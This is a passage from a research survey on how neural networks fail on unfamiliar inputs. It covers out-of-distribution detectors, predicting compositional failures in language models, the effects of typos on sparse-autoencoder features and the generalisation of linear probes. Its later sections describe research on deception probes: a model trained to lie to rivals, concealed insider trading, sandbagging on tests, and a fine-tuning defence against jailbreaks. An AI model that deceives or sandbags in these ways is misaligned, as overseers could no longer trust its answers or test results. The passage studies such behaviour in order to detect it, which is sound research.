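*More Than a Toy* (2022) uses a third definition of dimension, based on how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. By this definition, pretrained networks have a higher effective dimension than random ones, whereas Chou and colleagues found the opposite when they measured class clouds. The paper concludes that dimension alone cannot explain why pretraining helps, and that it matters more whether the main directions line up with the task. A claim that "high-dimensional networks generalise better" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which definition of dimension it uses and what the networks are better at.

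### How a single unfamiliar image changes the activations

The measures so far describe whole networks, so they can be used to rank two networks but not to flag a particular image as a problem. Flagging an image requires knowing how unfamiliar images affect the activations.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* that the outputs of image and text networks often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in training. Such a network becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs instead of confidently choosing a wrong class.

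They traced the drift to the length of the activations. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a fixed offset. In a trained network, the activations of familiar inputs lie largely along the few directions that the matrix amplifies most. Activations from unfamiliar inputs align less well with these directions, so the product is shorter, and this shortening accumulates from layer to layer. By the last layers, the fixed offsets dominate the result. They measured this effect on rotated digits, noisy CIFAR-10 images, and sketches and artistic renderings of ImageNet classes. They also derived it for a simplified deep network, in which training leaves each layer with almost a single dominant direction.

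If activations shrink, feature readouts should also shrink on average, and more of them will fall below their thresholds. A weak "snout" readout would be a miss on a sketch of a dog but correct on a picture with no animal in it. Kang and colleagues measured the total length, not individual features, so their results suggest a tendency towards misses but don't show which features are missed.

They also found exceptions that look more like false alarms. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits made the activation vectors longer in every layer and pushed the outputs away from the constant. This fits the idea that an attacker searches for the directions that the weights amplify.

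When researchers blurred the photographs given to a network that estimated people's ages, its activations shrank, but when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the activations grew. The network also predicted higher ages for the noisy faces. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, but they did not locate the feature, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, an ordinary corruption caused a feature error in the strict sense, because the network's readout for wrinkles also responds to noise.

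The drift toward a constant answer can be useful if that answer is a safe one. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so a network that predicts these average rewards will decline. The network declined more often as the images became less like those it was trained on, while an ordinary classifier kept answering.

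### Detecting unfamiliar images by distance

If unfamiliar images give unusual activations, a monitor could flag them. A common method measures the Mahalanobis distance between an image's activation and the average activation of each training class. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where activations usually vary less. A deviation of one unit adds 0.25 to the squared distance in a direction where the variance is 4, but 100 where the variance is 0.01. The method flags the image if even the nearest class is too far away.

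*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tested a Mahalanobis detector on many pretrained networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data and five other image collections as the unfamiliar data. At thresholds that let through 95% of ImageNet images, the detector also let through an average of 25% to 57% of unfamiliar images across the five collections, depending on the network.

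A network's accuracy did not predict how well it would detect unfamiliar images. Two vision transformers with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.5% and 83.6%, missed 43% and 25% of them. The miss rate varied even more with the kind of image. With activations from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, the detector missed 1.4% of the wildlife and plant photographs from iNaturalist and 77% of the images in a collection whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's.

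Janiak and colleagues found that two properties of the activations for familiar images together tracked these differences. The first is local dimensionality, which describes how many directions an activation's nearest neighbours spread into. The second is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Networks with a low product of the two tended to detect unfamiliar images better. As in the work on transfer, the prediction is based on geometry and requires no unfamiliar data, but it uses a different definition of dimension and concerns detection rather than transfer.

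Mueller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, showed that the lengths of activations vary much more within and between classes than the detector's statistical model assumes, which weakens detection even in accurate networks. In tests by Janiak and colleagues on 21 networks, scaling every activation to length one lowered the average share of missed images from 40.4% to 37.6%. But it made detection worse for some networks, including the best one, possibly because it discards the shrinkage in activations that Kang and colleagues found for unfamiliar inputs.

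Janiak and colleagues then used the product of the two properties to choose the scaling strength for each network, which lowered the average only slightly further, to 37.2%. Under their rule, they usually chose the strength with the highest product, even though a low product was better when they compared different networks. They acknowledge that a relationship across networks need not hold within a single network, but the discrepancy makes it hard to say what the product measures.

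Compressing features harms transfer but may help a network detect images from unfamiliar classes. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared two layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The later layer was far closer to neural collapse. Averaged over eight other image collections, its detection error was 69%, compared with 91% for the earlier layer, but its transfer error was 84%, compared with 57%. If familiar classes form tight clusters, an image from an unfamiliar class is more likely to fall outside them, but the features no longer contain the details needed to classify it.

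The amount of collapse did not rank different networks in the same way. A second network's corresponding earlier layer was more collapsed than the first's, yet its transfer error was only 42%. Chou and colleagues also found neural collapse to be a less consistent predictor than effective dimension across networks.

A detector of unfamiliar images can flag an unusual activation, but even a perfect detector would not identify which feature readouts are wrong, or whether any are. The readouts for an unfamiliar image may all be correct, and interference can produce a false readout while the activation as a whole looks ordinary.

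### Detecting mistakes from several layers

A more direct approach is to train a monitor to predict whether the network's answer is wrong. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) does this for a ResNet-50 that classifies 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The monitor summarises how activations at five depths vary across the image at different scales. A small second network then uses the sequence of summaries to estimate the chance of a mistake.

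The monitor's AUROC was 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96 in three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The average of 0.79 is misleading because two runs worked very well and the other was no better than guessing. A preliminary test with a ResNet-18 instead of the ResNet-50 gave 0.52.

The proposed explanation is that activations change more abruptly between layers when the network is about to make a mistake. The measured difference averages only 1.9%, and the values for right and wrong answers overlap heavily. If both groups are roughly normally distributed, this difference alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54, so it cannot account for the two successful runs. Removing the frequency analysis that the explanation depends on also raised the AUROC in one run from 0.91 to 0.96, although the two versions were trained for different lengths of time.

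The other methods' scores are also puzzling. The network's own confidence scored 0.51, although classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.33, which is worse than guessing. Arunan J drew both the training examples and the scored mistakes from the CIFAR-10 validation set and does not explain how they differ. If they overlap, the monitor may have partly memorised individual images.

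The monitor's training included rotated, noisy and adversarial images, but the reported scores cover only natural mistakes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. These scores therefore give no evidence that it can recognise failures under distribution shift or attack.

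## Language models on new combinations of concepts and on misspelled text

Many unusual requests to language models combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways. A model may correctly name who wrote *1984* and give George Orwell's birth year, yet give the wrong birth year for the author of *1984*. Nobody can test every combination, so Lu and colleagues tried to predict the failures from the model's activations for each concept alone. They call the task Adversarial Concept Search, although it involves no perturbation.

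### Scoring a combination before testing it

The method has four steps.

1. Record the activations at one layer of the residual stream for inputs that contain each concept separately. For the Orwell question, these are the last-token activations for "author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell".
2. Find the cluster that each activation belongs to and subtract the cluster's average. Activations group together by prompt format and type of task, and this shared part would otherwise dominate the angles.
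3. Compute a score, called compositional interference, from the angles between the resulting directions.
4. Rank the combinations by score and expect the highest-scoring ones to fail most often.

The score adapts the local coherence measure from the theory of sparse recovery. If a combination involves n directions a₁ to aₙ, then

CI = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, where the sum runs over every other direction j.

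For example, the commands "jump left twice" and "walk left twice" can be compared using invented angles. "Left" and "twice" are 60 degrees apart, which gives an overlap of 0.50. "Jump" is 80 degrees from "left" (0.17) and 70 from "twice" (0.34), while "walk" is 85 degrees from "left" (0.09) and 80 from "twice" (0.17). In both commands, "twice" has the largest total overlap with the other two words, 0.84 in the first and 0.67 in the second. Dividing by three gives scores of 0.28 and 0.22, so the method predicts that the model is more likely to fail on "jump left twice".

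Combined inputs are needed to choose the layer, though not to compute the ranking. Lu and colleagues chose the layer by checking how well each layer's scores predicted failures on a tenth of the combinations. For a new task, someone would have to test some combinations first or guess the layer. A middle layer would be a reasonable guess, since the chosen layers were typically around layer 5 of 10 in small networks and layers 12 and 13 of 27 in a language model.

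### A synthetic command language

Lu and colleagues first tried the method on SCAN, an artificial language of about a dozen words. The network's task is to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained small transformers, with activations of 8 to 64 numbers, on 4% to 80% of the possible commands. To get a direction for each word, they averaged the activations at that word across the commands containing it.

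Networks trained on few of the commands gave similar directions to words with similar roles, while networks trained on most of them gave the words directions closer to right angles with each other. This happened even with 64 dimensions, more than enough for a dozen words to all be at right angles, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the only reason for the overlaps.

The researchers used PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, to measure how well the score ranks commands within one network. It is roughly the result of going down the ranking, recording at each failure the share of items so far that were failures, and averaging those shares. If the first and third of four items are failures, the shares are 1 and 2/3 and the average is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of a long list scores about the overall failure rate.

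The ranking beat that baseline in all 11 settings where the network was neither nearly perfect nor mostly wrong, but the gains varied a lot. A 64-dimensional network trained on 8% of the commands failed on 4.3% of the test commands, and the ranking's PR-AUC was 0.146, more than three times the baseline. For an 8-dimensional network trained on the same share, the PR-AUC was 0.572 against a baseline of 0.532.

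Longer commands are harder and contain more words, which could explain the trend, but it mostly remained when the researchers compared commands of equal length. It was weakest for two-word commands, where a typical mistake was to answer "jump twice" with three jumps. Lu and colleagues describe this mistake as confusion between operators rather than interference between "jump" and "twice". It could still be interference between "twice" and the absent word "thrice", which the score would not measure because it only includes words in the command.

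The geometry might also just reflect the training data. In 11 of 13 settings, the score correlated more strongly with correct answers than word frequency or co-occurrence did. In a stricter test, the researchers trained networks on identical data with different random seeds and kept the 75 that were not close to perfect. They then predicted each network's failures using its own ranking and the rankings from the other 74. On average, a network's own ranking predicted its failures better than about 55% of the other rankings did, compared with 50% by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of what the score predicts is common to networks trained on the same data.

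*Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models* (An and Du, 2026) proposes a different internal measure, which quantifies how well a network's representations preserve the way a combination is built from its parts. Lu and colleagues point out that this approach needs activations for the combinations themselves, so it can't identify combinations for which no input exists yet.

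### Two-hop questions

The Orwell question is a two-hop question, because the second query ("birth year of George Orwell") depends on the answer to the first ("author of 1984"). Lu and colleagues used 26 sets of such questions and kept only the questions for which the model answered both single queries correctly, so any failure came from combining them. When each query has one direction, the score is half the absolute cosine between the two directions.

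They sorted the questions by score, divided them into bins, and compared each bin's score with its average accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was −0.855. The table shows the strength of this correlation and of the correlation across individual questions. In every case, more interference went with lower accuracy.

| Model | Correlation over bins | Correlation over single questions | PR-AUC | Failure rate (baseline) |
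|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.855 | 0.210 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.902 | 0.146 | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.914 | 0.207 | 0.699 | 0.603 |

The correlation over bins is of little use for predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Averaging over many questions removes almost all the variation in difficulty that is unrelated to the score, so a weak trend can look nearly perfect. OLMo, for example, has the weakest correlation over single questions but a stronger correlation over bins than Llama. Llama's correlation over single questions is 0.21, which means the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether it answers correctly.

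PR-AUC is a better measure of whether the ranking is useful. For Llama, the ranking's PR-AUC is about 40% of the way from that of a random ranking to that of a perfect one, and for the other two models it is a little under a quarter of the way. That would help a tester decide which questions to write first. But Llama fails on 78% of these questions, so a tester choosing at random would usually find a failure within a few tries.

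In OLMo and Qwen, the questions with the highest scores were not the hardest. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of these feature overlaps may be constructive, as Prieto and colleagues found for features that usually occur together, and the score doesn't distinguish these from harmful ones.

The result also depends on subtracting the cluster averages. Without this step, the correlation over single questions in Llama changed from negative to positive (+0.178), and the PR-AUC fell to 0.778, just below the baseline. Higher scores still went with more failures within each pair of clusters, but pooling the pairs hid this trend because they differed in typical score and typical accuracy. The researchers identified Llama's clusters by eye and used an automatic method for the other two models.

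The score may partly distinguish easy types of question from hard ones. Across whole question sets rather than single questions, its correlation with accuracy was −0.61 for Llama. The correlations for OLMo (−0.36) and Qwen (−0.25) were weaker, and neither was statistically significant. The trend within pairs of clusters suggests that question type does not explain everything.

### Facts in other languages

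Lu and colleagues treated answering a factual question in another language as a combination of the fact and the language. They took the fact's direction from the English version of the question. They represented the language by the set of perpendicular directions that captured 99% of the variation in 8,000 samples of ordinary text. The score is roughly the average absolute overlap between the fact's direction and the language's directions. If the score works, a developer can use it to find facts that a model is likely to get wrong in Russian without first translating them.

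They ranked facts separately within each of ten languages, because a language that is hard overall would otherwise dominate the ranking. The table gives the PR-AUC for five of the languages, with the failure rate in brackets.

| Language | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.419 (0.219) | 0.380 (0.316) | 0.242 (0.217) |
| Spanish | 0.509 (0.326) | 0.607 (0.472) | 0.349 (0.243) |
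| Russian | 0.495 (0.331) | 0.870 (0.717) | 0.575 (0.400) |
| Japanese | 0.697 (0.610) | 0.412 (0.398) | 0.372 (0.309) |
| Chinese | 0.650 (0.587) | 0.663 (0.588) | 0.226 (0.237) |

The ranking was better than random for 29 of the 30 pairs of model and language, although the gain for Japanese in Llama-2-7B was too small to be significant. The exception was Chinese in Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a large amount of Chinese text, retrieves some facts directly in Chinese. If so, an angle measured from the English version would be irrelevant for those facts.

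That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and two other results complicate it. Qwen answers French questions more accurately than Chinese ones, yet the score works for French. Chinese also has the weakest correlation over single questions in Llama-3.2-3B (−0.081), so part of the problem may be unrelated to Qwen's training.

Predicting which topics are hard in a given language worked less well than ranking individual facts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation across 20 topics was significantly negative in five of the ten languages.

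In all these experiments, the failures are wrong answers, and the researchers did not read out either concept while the model answered the combined question. Interference might have corrupted a feature, or the model might have represented both concepts correctly and failed at a later step. The directions also only roughly approximate features, since the activation for "author of 1984" contains much more than one property.

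Geometric findings about concept directions can also mislead in other ways. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, showed that random data can produce results similar to those that an earlier, prize-winning paper had taken as evidence of how language models arrange concepts. This problem is less likely to explain the results of Lu and colleagues, who used the angles to predict failures and found that randomly shuffled scores did worse. But nobody has changed the angle between two concepts and checked whether the model gets better or worse at combining them, so the overlap may be correlated with the failures without causing them.

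### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 2025) found in 270 small transformers that an internal pattern can predict behaviour without producing it. They trained each transformer to decide whether a sequence of brackets was valid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts any sequence with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one.

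The researchers then tested the networks on sequences such as "())(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. All the networks had been at least 99% accurate on familiar sequences. On the test sequences, 66 networks accepted every one, following the counting rule, and 28 rejected at least 90%, largely following the nesting rule. Most of the others were in between.

Li and colleagues tried to predict this behaviour from attention on familiar sequences. Each attention module contains several heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. The researchers looked for heads whose weights tracked depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In "())(", the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the negative depth means the sequence breaks the nesting rule. They counted a head as depth-tracking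 if its weights separated negative depths from non-negative ones in at least 80% of the sequences that contained both.

Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test sequences. This is partly due to architecture, since one-layer networks never had these heads and never learned the rule. But the heads also helped predict behaviour among networks with the same number of layers and weight decay, wherever those networks differed widely from one another.

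The heads themselves were less stable than the prediction. Of those that tracked depth on familiar sequences, 23% no longer did so reliably on the test sequences. Some heads more specifically favoured tokens whose depth had the same sign as the last token's, and a quarter of these switched to favouring negative depths. So a description of a head based on familiar inputs may be wrong after a shift, even when the head's presence correctly predicts what the whole network will do.

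On unfamiliar test sequences, twelve one-layer networks trained without weight decay accepted any sequence that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. This rule would have misclassified half of the invalid sequences in the familiar data, yet the networks were over 99% accurate there. Many one-layer networks seemed to follow the same rule temporarily early in training. Li and colleagues suspect that the behaviour comes from a leftover mechanism that the networks learned to suppress on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

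To test whether the predictive heads caused the behaviour, the researchers set all attention weights equal. Networks with heads that favoured negative depths on the test sequences then followed the nesting rule less well, so attention had helped those networks follow it. Networks with sign-matching heads followed the rule better, so these heads apparently hindered the rule even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. Changing every head at once could have mixed up the effects of different heads, but changing one at a time gave weaker results in the same directions.

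The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.5% on average. A researcher who tested only familiar sequences would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered, despite their large effects on unfamiliar ones.

Both Li and Lu made predictions about unmodified models, which are the kind someone needs when deciding whether to trust a model. But the correlations they relied on may not hold for a different model or after further training. For example, a network trained to have depth-tracking heads would not necessarily follow the nesting rule. Li and colleagues also needed hundreds of similar networks to find their correlation, which would be far too expensive with large language models. Lu and colleagues avoided that cost by comparing questions within one model.

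### Misspelled text

Typos usually leave a text's meaning intact. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used sparse autoencoders to study how typos affect a model's features. They trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, and the autoencoders on simple children's stories that another model had written without spelling mistakes. The GPT-2 model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was split into tokens.

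The researchers then added typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with ones nearby on the keyboard, or changing the capitalisation, with one typo per affected word. The number of different dictionary entries active somewhere in a passage rose with the share of affected words. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more entries were active than in the clean version.

Typos also lowered the accuracy of larger models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9% and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. Most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos.

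Llama's score may have fallen partly because the model had memorised some of the questions, since typos could plausibly disrupt the recall of a memorised question more than the understanding of a new one. On a version of the benchmark designed to exclude questions that models had seen in training, Llama lost only 7.4 points even with typos in 75% of the words. However, the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

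The number of active dictionary entries in Llama rose with the typo rate, by up to about 10% on this second benchmark. This does not show that the extra entries caused the wrong answers, because a higher typo rate increases both. A more informative test would hold the typo rate fixed and check whether the model was more often wrong on questions with more extra entries.

### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine two signs of unfamiliar text into one number, which they call the energy score:

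F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

x is the activation, zᵢ is the strength of dictionary entry i, and Dz is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The first term is the squared reconstruction error divided by s, the median of that error on the autoencoder's training data. The second term adds more for rarer entries, with pᵢ being the share of training examples on which entry i was active. With natural logarithms, an entry active on one example in ten adds 2.2 at strength 1, and one active on one in a thousand adds 6.9. An entry active on half of the examples adds nothing.

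For the small GPT-2, the average energy score was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 on the same stories with typos in half of the words. With typos in a fifth of the words, the energy score separated clean from misspelled passages with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.57 for the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures their uncertainty. With typos in 80% of the words, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance both separated the passages almost perfectly. Results barely changed when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, even though this changes the individual entries it learns.

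The energy score flags unusual activations but, like the detectors of unfamiliar images, does not show whether any feature is wrong. Passages from Shakespeare scored 600.4 on average, higher than the stories with typos in half their words.

### Whether the extra entries are errors

Suresh and colleagues call the extra entries spurious, but they did not check them against an independent account of what the text contained. Some may be correct, because a model that reads single characters could have features for unusual letter sequences, which typos often create. The researchers also counted every distinct entry active anywhere in a passage, so more varied spelling could raise the count even if each entry fired only when it should.

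Other extra entries may be errors of the dictionary. The autoencoders for the small GPT-2 were trained only on clean stories, so they might represent an unfamiliar activation from misspelled text with many poorly fitting entries, as may have happened with the attacked images in Gorton and Lewis's experiment. The higher reconstruction error on misspelled text fits this explanation. Retraining from a new starting point doesn't rule it out, because every autoencoder learned from the same stories. The explanation is weaker for Llama, whose autoencoder learned from a million real chat conversations that must have included many typos.

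The remaining possibility is that the model itself represents properties that the text does not have. Researchers could distinguish these cases by training a second dictionary on misspelled text. If the extra entries disappeared, the first dictionary was probably the cause. If they remained, researchers would still have to check each one against the text.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, studied individual neurons instead of using dictionaries. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word. In some definitions they inserted a random letter or digit into an important word. Typos usually split a word into more tokens, so the researchers also made a control version that was spelled correctly but split into the same number of tokens. They defined "typo neurons" as the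 0.5% of neurons whose activity on misspelled definitions most exceeded their activity on both the original and control versions.

If the extra activity were only noise, switching these neurons off should not lower accuracy. The table shows the Gemma 2 models' percentage accuracy before and after switching them off. The clean questions are ones that each model had answered correctly.

| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Typos, before | Typos, after |
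|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 84 | 86 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 93 | 93 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 96 | 95 | 91 |

Switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by at most 3 points, so the typo neurons matter more to the model's accuracy than random ones do. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the typo neurons help to repair typos. But switching them off lowered accuracy at least as much on clean text as on misspelled text, so they may be important for processing text in general.

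When a model answered correctly despite a typo, more of the typo neurons were in layers roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the way through the network. When the 9B and 27B models failed, more were in the earliest layers. Some of the extra activity on misspelled text is therefore associated with recovering the meaning and some with losing it, and a count of active features does not distinguish between the two.

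### Training the extra entries away

Suresh and colleagues tried to reduce mistakes by suppressing the extra dictionary entries that may cause them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its entries on error-filled transcripts of spoken passages moved closer to their average on the correct text. The model's accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but its accuracy on the correct text rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap only shrank from 10.5 to 9.6 points. The fine-tuning seems mainly to have made the model better at the task, with little effect specific to transcription errors.

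They applied the same method to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Successful jailbreaks activated more entries at the last token of the prompt than unsuccessful ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to bring its entries on successful jailbreaks closer to their average on unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU dropped by 0.09%, and the model refused no more harmless requests than before.

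This is a strong result as a defence, but it doesn't show that the extra entries were feature errors. The fine-tuning pushed the model towards its average internal state just before refusing a request, which should produce refusals whether or not any feature had been wrong.

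## Concept detectors trained on language model activations

A probe can fail on new data even when the model's activation represents the property correctly, because the probe may project the activation onto the wrong direction. A better probe can fix this probe error, but not a feature error, in which the activation itself no longer represents the property or falsely indicates it.

When a probe fails on new data, training another probe on activations from that data can help show whether the activations lack the information or the old probe didn't use it. If the new probe works on fresh examples, this suggests that the activations contained the information, though the new probe may rely on a cue that merely accompanies the property in the new data. If the new probe also fails, the information may be missing or in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

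### A truth probe that ranked answers backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a simple game to produce an extreme probe error. The system prompt gave the model a secret bit, and a user who claimed to be an ally or a rival asked for it. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied to rivals every time. The model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so a probe couldn't succeed by reading the output letter.

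A probe trained on ally trials to detect the true bit had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth from its activations.

The first probe's training data did not distinguish the true bit from the answer the game calls for. With an ally, the two are always the same, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing". With a rival, the two are opposites, and the probe's AUROC is 0.994 for the called-for answer and therefore 0.006 for the truth.

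Matching labels make this error possible but do not guarantee it. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, yet probes trained on their ally trials still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Accuracy on ally trials does not reveal the error. In a Llama model that Jayabahu instructed to deceive, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival trials.

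The score of 1.000 shows only that the probe could read the bit from the activations. The prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may have read a copy that the model no longer used. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Deception probes on new datasets

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar gap with more realistic text. They trained a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Two involve insider trading, which the model may conceal either in a report or when asked to confirm what it did. The third involves sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging.

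The researchers then trained probes directly on the new datasets, using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. These probes reached 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The activations did separate honest from deceptive responses, so most of the original shortfall was due to the probe. But a probe trained on sandbagging data might detect something specific to sandbagging instead of a general deception feature.

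A further experiment partly addresses that doubt. For each new dataset, Yoo and Skapars chose a small set of components by repeatedly adding the one that most improved AUROC on that dataset, but they always fitted the probe's weights on role-play. With 8 to 15 components, the probes scored about 0.93 on the reports and 0.83 on sandbagging, close to probes trained on the new data. Weights learned from role-play can therefore detect deception in other datasets if the probe ignores most components. However, the search used labelled examples from the new datasets, so it doesn't offer a way to prepare a probe for unlabelled data.

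The useful components were hard to identify by numerical criteria alone. Choosing those with the most variance worked only on the confirmations, where the original probe already did well. Choosing those that the role-play probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using the full activations. Even with the components that best separated the sandbagging data, a probe that learned its weights from role-play scored below chance, possibly because some of those components point in opposite directions in the two datasets.

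Selecting components by plain-language descriptions worked better. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that contrast should carry over to other settings. The highest score was 6, and the researchers kept the 19 components that received it in two separate runs. A probe on these 19 raised the AUROC on the reports from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the searched components. On sandbagging, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. These results come from one model and one training dataset, and nobody checked whether the model itself uses the chosen components.

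Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used role-played characters, rather than a deception dataset, to find directions in a model's activations. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions in which these averages differed. Probes restricted to the top three directions transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets than probes on full activations. The restricted probes sometimes did worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset, perhaps because ordinary probes gain some of their accuracy from cues specific to that dataset.

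The same researchers also tested five datasets of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. "Sycophancy" may cover two different properties, in which case a probe for one isn't wrong when it fails to detect the other. However, some of the test sets are very small, with as few as 22 examples.

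### Different meanings of deception

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested one set of probes on two meanings of deception. They trained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for true but unfinished statements, which followed a system prompt that called the assistant either honest or deceptive. The statements were identical under both prompts, so only the prompt determined the label.

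The best probe scored 0.992 on a new dataset where context again defined deception and the answers were identical in honest and deceptive situations. The best score was 0.706 on another dataset, where the situation stayed the same and the answer itself was either honest or deceptive. A probe that detects deceptive situations would succeed on the first dataset but could not distinguish honest from deceptive answers on the second, because the situation is the same for both. Whether its result on the second dataset is an error depends on whether the user wanted to detect deceptive situations or deceptive answers.

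Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size also matters, because an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.964 on the second dataset. The 0.992 on the first dataset is also less certain because it comes from only 54 examples. Bajwa and Poesio's probes for two other behaviours also lost accuracy on new data. The best probe for high-stakes situations fell from 0.996 on familiar data to 0.755 on real conversations, where a simpler probe scored 0.774. The best sycophancy probe fell less, from 0.976 to 0.879, but its new data used the same template and changed only the topic, to arithmetic.

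Role-play makes it unclear what counts as a lie. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may state that a film crew staged the Moon landing, which is false but fits the character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues count such a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a default assistant. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to distinguish true from false answers placed after the same character prompt.

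Three tests checked what those probes were detecting by setting truth against another property. In one, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is false but follows it, so a probe that detects obedience scores the false answer higher. Another test gives the model a character who privately believes a false sum, and a third uses earlier examples to make false answers more likely than true ones. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with instructions, passed all three. The activations therefore contained information about truth, but the earlier probes had learned directions that mixed it with other properties.

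Comparing the directions of different truth probes can help explain when they transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of probes trained on different tasks had cosines below 0.5, and that transfer succeeded only between probes with similar directions. "Orthogonal" overstates this result, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) instead uses a cosine that accounts for how much activations vary in each direction, and finds that it explains at least 95% of the variation in transfer. The paper also argues that general truth directions exist alongside domain-specific ones, which would explain why some probes transfer widely and others hardly at all.

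This links geometry to errors much more closely than most of the earlier evidence does, but it is of limited use as a warning. Comparing two probes requires first training one on the new domain, and the labels needed for that could also be used to test the old probe directly.

### Which of two correlated features a probe learns

A probe can confuse two properties of text, just as an image classifier can confuse cows with grass. In a series of experiments in 2026, researchers measured which property a classifier follows when two always occur together in training. For example, they trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B activations to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on English code and Spanish prose. They repeated this for 663 pairs of properties drawn from a set of 37.

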